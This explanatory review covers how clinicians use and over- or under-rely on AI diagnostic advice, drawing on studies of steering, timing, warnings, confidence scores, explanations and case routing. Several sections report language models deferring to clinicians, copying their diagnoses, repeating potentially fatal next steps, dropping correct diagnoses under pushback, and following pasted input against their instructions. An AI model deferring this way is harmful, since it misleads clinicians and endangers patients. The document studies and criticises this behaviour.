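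The junior specialists relied on PULSE too little, even though it sometimes misled them. Adopting its first diagnosis in every case would have scored 57%, higher than any of the five specialists scored. Under the equal-cost rule, they should have switched whenever they were less than about 57% sure of their own diagnosis, and physicians who are right only a third of the time should rarely be more confident than that. Huang, Ling and colleagues did not record confidence for each case, so it is unclear whether the specialists were overconfident or distrusted PULSE.

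PULSE's errors had recognisable patterns. It tended to choose a rarer or more elaborate form of a disease than the evidence supported, and it leaned towards a cancer diagnosis when there was a mass or a severely abnormal blood result. A clinician who knew this could assume a lower accuracy for those outputs, and so use a lower deference threshold.

Another six physicians had PULSE's output from the start of each case. Three junior specialists put the right diagnosis first in 45% to 60% of cases and three residents in 49% to 62%, so some of them did better than PULSE alone. The six physicians' final diagnoses correlated less closely with PULSE's (0.29 to 0.75) than did those of the physicians who diagnosed first (0.72 to 0.88). This runs against the expectation that early advice leaves less room for independent judgement, but different people worked in the two conditions, and six is too few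 to separate the effect of timing from differences between the physicians.

### Clinicians also steer the model

Clinicians often tell a language model what they suspect, and this can influence its recommendations. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect using 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 configurations of eight language models.

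The researchers first gave each model the case alone. They then gave it the same case with a clinician's list of diagnoses and proposed next steps, and told it to do its own analysis. An expert version of the list contained the right diagnosis, while a misleading version omitted it and proposed steps that an inexperienced clinician might take. They ran each case 20 times.

When models received the expert's list, their diagnoses matched at least three of the clinician's in 93.5% of runs, up from 65.8%. The right diagnosis appeared in the models' lists 20.4 percentage points more often, partly because they copied it from the input. With the misleading list, the right diagnosis appeared 5.4 points less often on average, with losses of up to 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost none for Gemini 3 Pro. Models also repeated harmful next steps, including an average of 32% of those that clinicians had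 judged potentially fatal.

Lopez and colleagues call this content steering, meaning that the model's output includes more of the clinician's ideas than it would have produced alone. It is harder to notice than flattery because the output reads as an independent analysis. They found a similar shift in data from a trial in which physicians used GPT-4o before or after forming their own opinion.

A clinician's description of a scan can affect a model's diagnosis even when the clinician doesn't suggest one. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* describes a study in which readers wrote down what they saw on brain scans and GPT-4.1 suggested diagnoses from their descriptions. Three language models were right 79% to 84% of the time when given neuroradiologists' descriptions, and as little as about 71% of the time when given residents'. If a reader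 misses an abnormality, the description leaves it out, and the model's suggestions can't account for it.

### Why agreement after a dialogue is weak evidence

Steering breaks the assumption that the AI's errors are unrelated to the clinician's reasons. Suppose the clinician tells the AI that they suspect an embolism, and that in a share s of cases it repeats this diagnosis whatever the truth. In the rest it gives an independent answer with accuracy a. The likelihood ratio of agreement is then

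(s + (1 − s)a)/(s + (1 − s)(1 − a))

For a clinician who is 80% sure and an AI with an accuracy of 85%, the illustrative results are as follows.

| Share of cases in which the AI repeats the clinician | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Probability of embolism if the AI agrees | Probability if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67 | 96% | 41% |
| A quarter | 2.45 | 91% | 41% |
| Half | 1.61 | 87% | 41% |
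| Nine tenths | 1.08 | 81% | 41% |

As an AI repeats the clinician's own view more often, its agreement loses nearly all its value as evidence. Disagreement becomes rarer but still deserves full weight in this simple model, because an AI that contradicts the clinician cannot have been repeating them. A clinician who learns trust from agreement will also come to place the most trust in whichever model repeats them most often.

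The same problem arises when the clinician argues back. Lopez and colleagues let each model choose a diagnosis and then presented an argument against it. The argument favoured the right diagnosis if the model had been wrong, and a plausible wrong one if it had been right. The likelihood ratio of a switch is the rate at which models abandoned wrong diagnoses divided by the rate at which they abandoned right ones. The higher this ratio, the more a switch should reassure the clinician.

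The last column applies these ratios to the embolism case. The AI has returned "no embolism", the probability has fallen to 41%, and the clinician argues for embolism until the AI's output changes. The ratios come from other diseases, so the percentages are only illustrative.

| Model | Switched to the right diagnosis | Switched to a wrong diagnosis | Likelihood ratio | Probability of embolism after a switch |
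|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% | 1.00 | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% | 1.03 | 42% |
| Qwen3 80B, instruct version | 93.5% | 74.6% | 1.25 | 47% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 1.89 | 57% |
| GPT-5, most reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 4.2 | 75% |
| Qwen3 80B, thinking version | 11.9% | 6.6% | 1.8 | 56% |

A clinician who treats the switch as a new opinion from an AI that is right 85% of the time would return to 80%, where they started. With GPT-4o, they should have stayed at 42%. The dialogue would have cancelled the effect of good contrary advice without adding any evidence about the patient.

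A model that rarely switches its diagnosis will often keep a wrong one. GPT-5 with the most reasoning kept its diagnosis in about 74% of the cases where it was wrong and the clinician was right. When it doesn't switch, the clinician's estimate that their own diagnosis is right should therefore fall only slightly, from 41% to 36%.

At least one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, abandoned a correct diagnosis more often when the clinician merely asserted a wrong one (74% of the time) than when the clinician gave reasons for it (43%). Lopez and colleagues suggest that the model may treat a bare assertion as authoritative, but they did not test this. Because models differ so much and developers replace them often, clinicians cannot assume these figures apply to a newer product.

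Clinicians can restore some of the model's lost independence. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's differential before sharing one's own, at least with models that switch easily. Telling the model that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning also helped. GPT-5 without reasoning included the right diagnosis in 75.5% of runs on its own and 65.1% with the misleading list, and adding this statement closed the gap. Neither method helps if the clinician's description of the patient omits the decisive finding.

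Clinicians may not be looking for an independent opinion when they consult a language model. Rahdari and colleagues watched 12 clinicians work through difficult written cases with language models. The clinicians typed in plenty of detail about the patient but mostly used the models to look up facts and confirm their ideas, often scanning the output for one supporting point before moving on. The pattern may not be typical, given the small sample, but steering does the most damage when clinicians use models this way.

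### AI Consult at Penda Health

All of these studies used written cases or past scans, but clinicians at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, have used a language model while seeing patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs OpenAI models in the background while a clinician records the history, orders tests and prescribes. It rates each part of the visit green, yellow or red and raises an alert when it detects a possible mistake. For example, a clinician who overlooks a patient's anaemia might see a suggestion to order an iron test.

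The primary report, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), compares visits by clinicians who had AI Consult with visits by clinicians who did not. The New Yorker's *If AI can diagnose patients, what are doctors for?* (2025) reports 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors as the main result, and notes that Penda carried out the evaluation with OpenAI and that it had not been peer reviewed. These percentages are relative reductions, so if 30 of every 100 visits without AI Consult had a diagnostic error (an invented figure), about 25 of every 100 visits with it would too.

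Physicians and two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rated the visits for errors. The models' ratings suggested a larger benefit than the physicians' did. The physicians' ratings are safer to rely on, because a model may give better ratings to care that follows the advice of a closely related model.

The report also tracked alerts over time. The share of visits in which the first rating in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group during the study, but stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. The researchers conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before any alert appeared. The deference threshold leaves out this benefit, because a clinician who has learned from earlier advice no longer disagrees with the AI.

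Reliance also becomes harder to measure once clinicians stop making the mistakes they agree are mistakes. More of the remaining alerts will then be about points where they think the AI is wrong, so they could override a larger share without trusting the AI any less.

The report measures ignored advice by the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last rating in at least one category was red. Clinical error rates tracked the final colour, so red ratings were informative. But leaving a visit in red is not always underreliance, because AI Consult also made mistakes. In testing, it confused a cough syrup with an antibiotic of a similar name.

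Clinicians can also ignore an alert without disagreeing about the diagnosis. Robert Korom, Penda's chief medical officer, told The New Yorker that clinicians sometimes knew a patient did not need an antibiotic but knew the patient wanted one. A clinician who prescribes one anyway accepts the AI's diagnosis but overrides its advice on the prescription, so restating the AI's accuracy would not change that choice.

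## What changes clinicians' reliance on AI advice

A hospital can try to improve how clinicians use an AI by changing when they see its advice, what information comes with it, or which patients it covers. These changes affect different parts of the deference model. Timing affects the clinician's own confidence, which is independent of the AI's advice only if they form it before seeing that advice. A warning or a confidence score affects how accurate they expect the AI to be for a given patient. An explanation may add evidence about the patient, and a system that withholds advice leaves the clinician with nothing to accept or override.

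Any of these can change how much advice clinicians accept without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. The table shows the difference with invented figures for 100 disagreements, in which the AI is right 70 times and the clinician 30 times. At first the clinician accepts 60% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice.

| | No intervention | Halve all acceptance | Halve acceptance of wrong advice only |
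|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, out of 70 | 42 | 21 | 42 |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of 30 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Right final diagnoses, out of 100 | 60 | 45 | 66 |

Halving all acceptance prevents 6 wrong acceptances but also 21 right ones. That would be worthwhile only if accepting wrong advice did more than 3.5 times as much harm as rejecting right advice or, with equal harms, if the AI were right in fewer than 40 of the 100 disagreements. A researcher who tested only wrong advice would see the same benefit from both interventions, although halving all acceptance leads to 15 fewer right diagnoses and the other intervention leads to 6 more.

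### Seeing the advice before or after forming an opinion

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared physicians who saw an AI's analysis before giving their own with physicians who answered first and could revise their answers after seeing it. The 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its diagnoses with the physician's, point out where they differed and criticise each one.

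| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, −1.7 to 7.6 points), but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. The physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps.

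The AI alone outscored the unaided physicians by 12 points, so if showing its advice first only made them follow it more, their scores would probably still have risen. The averages do not separate cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong, and with a less accurate AI, showing the advice first might have lowered the scores. The trial is therefore better evidence that timing changes how much physicians rely on an AI than that it helps them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

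Physicians who answered first scored higher on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases after they saw the AI's advice, and lower in 12. Some of the rise may have come from looking at the case again, because the 75% baseline came from the same physicians' first answers and no group reconsidered a case without the AI.

When physicians were asked to answer first, their answers also unexpectedly influenced the AI. The physicians pasted them into the system along with the case, and they affected the AI's output even though its instructions were to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, and 3% when the AI had. The AI's agreement was therefore weaker evidence when the physician had answered first, for the reasons given in the discussion of steering.

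Software could keep the physician's and the AI's opinions independent by recording the physician's answer and withholding it from the AI until the AI has produced its own. Neither group in the trial worked this way.

Everett and colleagues credit the structured comparison for the improvement, because an earlier trial with the same cases found no significant benefit from ordinary GPT-4. But 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial were using generative AI for the first time, compared with 8% in this one, so experience may explain part of the difference.

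### Warnings about accuracy

The 44 physicians in the trial that NEJM Clinician summarised had completed 20 hours of AI training, but those who received flawed recommendations still scored lower. Qazi and colleagues then tested a behavioural nudge, a change to the screen meant to make physicians examine the advice more critically. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light for each recommendation.

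In the registered plan by Qazi and colleagues, three language models each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software uses the average rating to set the colour of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green at 100%. The nudge therefore gives physicians information about each case as well as a reason to reflect.

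The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). Different effects could produce that average. The nudge might have raised scores by about 15 points on the three cases with flawed advice and changed nothing on the others, or it might have raised them by 20 points on the flawed cases and lowered them by nearly 5 on the rest by making physicians doubt good advice.

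The two parts of the nudge should also work differently. ChatGPT's overall accuracy is the same for every case, so showing it can only move the deference threshold. The traffic light changes from case to case, so it can improve discrimination. The trial tested them together, so it cannot show which one helped.

The traffic light may also work less well on errors that an AI makes on its own. Qazi and colleagues inserted the errors themselves, and a language model may easily detect an error that another model would not have produced. When ChatGPT makes its own error, the models rating its recommendation may make the same one, especially since one of the three in the plan is GPT-5.1. A fairer test would use recommendations that contain ChatGPT's own errors.

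### When a confidence score helps

To be useful, a confidence score must be calibrated and must tend to be higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong. An AI that is right 85% of the time and displays 85% for every patient is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't help the clinician decide which advice to reject.

In the illustrative embolism case, the AI returns "no embolism" for 29 patients and is wrong for 12 of them. If it displays low confidence for 70% of its wrong outputs and 20% of its right ones, the low-confidence group contains about 12 patients, 71% of whom have an embolism. The high-confidence group contains about 17, of whom 21% do. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the clinician should keep their diagnosis of embolism in the first group and accept the AI's output in the second. They would then make about 7 wrong diagnoses, compared with 12 if they always accepted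 the AI's output.

Better calibrated confidence scores don't necessarily separate right answers from wrong ones more reliably. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained two small AI models to state their confidence when answering questions about medical images. On one set of questions, another method's scores were better calibrated, with an average error of 0.05 compared with 0.18 for theirs, but it did so by keeping its scores close to the model's average accuracy. It gave a right answer a higher score than a wrong one only 69% of the time, compared with 93% for Senoglu and colleagues' method. On the hardest questions, where the models were right less than a quarter of the time, no method separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance.

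Confidence ratings from current general-purpose models may do little to help clinicians decide when to rely on the models' advice. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compared three models with a panel of dermatologists. On 318 cases, the models' average confidence in their leading diagnosis was 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5, and it hardly differed between cases the panel found easy and cases it found difficult. A clinic that sent only low-confidence cases to a dermatologist would therefore fail to refer many of the difficult ones.

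A clinician given a good score still has to combine it with their own estimate, which the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did badly. *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a planned trial at the University of California, San Francisco, in which software would do this calculation. About 100 clinicians would estimate the probabilities of five diagnoses in patients with chest pain or breathlessness, then see either the AI's probability or their own estimate updated by Bayes' rule. Some displays would include a 95% confidence interval, and half of the AI's predictions would be deliberately misleading. The trial's page lists it as not yet accepting participants and gives no results.

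Automatic updating would correct the tendency to give AI too little weight. But on its own, it would make clinicians respond more strongly to both accurate and misleading predictions, so it will be important to compare these two effects. If the AI had used the same patient history as the clinician, the software could also count that evidence twice, an error known as correlation neglect.

### Explanations

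An explanation can help clinicians tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice if it gives them something to check. An explanation that only makes the AI's answer more convincing leads them to accept more of its advice, whether or not it is correct.

*Care to Explain?*, a 2024 *Radiology* study by Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice (summarised in RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*). In the study, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The advice came with either a local explanation, which drew a box around the suspicious area, or a global one, which showed similar images from past patients.

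| | Accuracy with local explanations | Accuracy with global explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The physicians also agreed or disagreed with the advice more quickly when they saw a box, whether or not the advice was right. Compared with global explanations, the boxes raised accuracy by 7.5 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 2.5 points when it was wrong. At these rates, local explanations would give more right diagnoses than global ones whenever the AI was right more than a quarter of the time. Most of that benefit could come from physicians accepting more advice. The boxes may also have made them slightly better at telling right advice from wrong, since the gain was larger than the loss, but the 2.5-point difference could be chance. With either kind of explanation, physicians were wrong about three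 times in four when the AI was wrong. A physician who looks where the box is may still see what the AI's label leads them to expect.

*Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, tested written explanations on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Participants diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. They saw either the AI's answer alone or the answer with an explanation from a large language model or images of similar conditions.

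The written explanations strengthened the effect of the AI's advice on lay people, whether the advice was right or wrong. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), explanations raised accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right, more than the answer alone did. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and 14.6% without one. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* adds that participants often found vague or generic explanations more convincing. They also relied more on the AI when they saw an explanation before forming their own view.

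The physicians were harder to mislead, though accounts differ on how much. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that wrong advice did not mislead them, while Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the effect shrinks sharply with clinical training but does not disappear. The physicians' accuracy improved by 25.8% with the AI's answer alone and by 17.7% with a written explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant.

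DHInsights reports that the explanations brought the physicians' confidence closer to their actual accuracy. This could help in practice, because a physician who knows when they are unsure can order another test.

Two experiments with radiologists had more favourable results. In the comparison of explanation formats described earlier, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 7.2% compared with the standard output and by 9.7% compared with a list of possible diagnoses. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 83.8% with an explainable AI and 79.1% with an AI that gave no explanation. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the gain must have come from fewer false alarms,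 with specificity of about 77% with explanations and 68% without. A greater readiness to report lesions cannot explain this gain, because it would have led to more false alarms.

In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems should not show users step-by-step reasoning. The steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and their resemblance to human thought may lead people to treat the model as an authority. Lack and colleagues cite research in which an explanation increased trust even when its content was random.

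This is a good reason not to treat the steps as a record of how the AI works. But they can still help a radiologist who checks them against the scan. Lay people usually cannot make that check, which may be why the *Nature Medicine* explanations misled them more. Lack and colleagues argue from theory and did not test clinicians, so the experiments with radiologists should count for more when judging whether such reasoning improves diagnosis.

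### One recommendation or several options

A system can also suggest several options, or only warn against bad ones, which leaves clinicians to make more of the decision themselves. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) expected this to reduce overreliance. Their experiment concerned treatment rather than diagnosis. Physicians decided how much fluid to give patients with sepsis and whether to use vasopressors, which raise blood pressure.

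The researchers first compared the AI's recommendations with doctors' past decisions for 6,928 patients. The recommendations were associated with better outcomes overall but were significantly less beneficial in some types of complex cases. The experiment used six such cases. Five specialists had rated the 14 to 16 possible treatments for each case, and a decision counted as optimal if it received the highest rating.

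The analysis included 228 US critical care physicians. Each worked on four to six cases, one without AI advice. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how often they would have chosen an optimal treatment if they had always followed the advice.

| Advice | Optimal choices | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
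| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who were given one recommendation did significantly better than those who were told which options to avoid. No form of advice produced results significantly different from working without AI, so the experiment does not show that a single recommendation helps. But it is evidence against the idea that less direct advice protects clinicians from a poor AI.

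The physicians did well with a single recommendation because many of them adjusted poor recommendations, not because they recognised when to follow one exactly. They chose the recommended treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without AI, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations. When the recommendation was poor, they chose a treatment one step away from it 38.8% of the time, up from 25.5% without AI, and these treatments were far more likely to be optimal than more distant ones. When the recommendation was good, the share choosing a neighbouring treatment fell from 48.7% to 21.3%.

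Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that disagreeing with a recommendation made physicians reconsider the patient, and a few physicians described this in their comments. But some of those who saw several options found the conflicting suggestions confusing, and 23 of those who saw options to avoid wanted advice on what to do.

The benefit of adjusting advice may not carry over to diagnosis. A physician can give slightly less fluid than the AI recommends, but there is no intermediate choice between embolism and no embolism.

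### Choosing which cases get advice

A system can also decide case by case whether the AI, the clinician or both should make the diagnosis. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, set this out as three linked choices. The system first decides whether to ask the clinician. If it does, it chooses what to show them, such as the AI's prediction, a confidence score or a warning, and then how to combine their answer with the AI's. The loss for one case is

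(1 − r) × L(AI's answer) + r × [L(combined answer) + c]

where r is 1 if the system asks the clinician and 0 if it does not, L is the harm from any error, and c is the cost of the clinician's time. The clinician's answer depends on what they see, so the system needs to predict a different answer for each possible display.

The next table applies this to three invented kinds of case. It gives the loss per 100 cases, counting each wrong diagnosis as 1 and the clinician's time as 5.

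| | AI alone | Clinician without the advice | Clinician with the advice | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI very sure | 4 | 12 + 5 = 17 | 7 + 5 = 12 | AI alone |
| AI fairly sure | 18 | 20 + 5 = 25 | 10 + 5 = 15 | Clinician with the advice |
| AI unsure | 35 | 20 + 5 = 25 | 26 + 5 = 31 | Clinician without the advice |

If clinicians become busier and their time costs 10 instead of 5, the AI should also handle the cases where it is fairly sure. At a cost of 20, it should handle all three kinds. The error rates don't change, so the system can recalculate the best choice without new data about the clinicians. Gao and colleagues designed their method to do this. It learns from past cases what happens under each arrangement, then finds a good policy for whatever costs apply.

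They tested it on recorded interactions between radiologists and AI, house-price predictions, and simulated people. In all three, its policies roughly matched or beat the alternatives. The method needs past data on the relevant arrangements. If a hospital has shown AI advice on every scan, for example, it has no record of how its radiologists would have done without it.

A system could use more than the AI's confidence to assign cases. HospiMedica reports that in the *Nature Medicine* study, the AI did better than people when signs of disease were subtle, while people did better when a photograph contained unusual features or irrelevant objects. The system could send photographs with such features or objects to a clinician even when the AI's confidence is high.

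Withholding advice can also deprive clinicians of information they would have used well. In the theoretical model of Amin and colleagues, withholding advice helps only clinicians who neglect shared evidence. The averages that justify withholding advice may also hide large differences between clinicians. In the invented cases where the AI is unsure, the advice raises the error rate from 20% to 26%. That average would result if half of the clinicians used the advice well and their error rate fell to 14%, while the other half were misled and theirs rose to 38%. Withholding the advice from everyone would return the overall rate to 20%, but showing it only to the clinicians who use it well would lower the rate to 17%.

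A hospital that shows the AI's uncertain predictions only to some clinicians would need to decide which clinicians see them from each clinician's record of right and wrong decisions, since seniority is a poor guide. It would also have to keep reviewing that decision, because clinicians who never see the uncertain predictions can't learn how to use them.

An AI system that hides its prediction can still give clinicians other information. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bondi and colleagues in which people performed better when they knew that the AI had passed a case to them but not what it had predicted. Knowing that the AI had low confidence could prompt a clinician to look more carefully or order another test, without giving them a doubtful diagnosis to follow.
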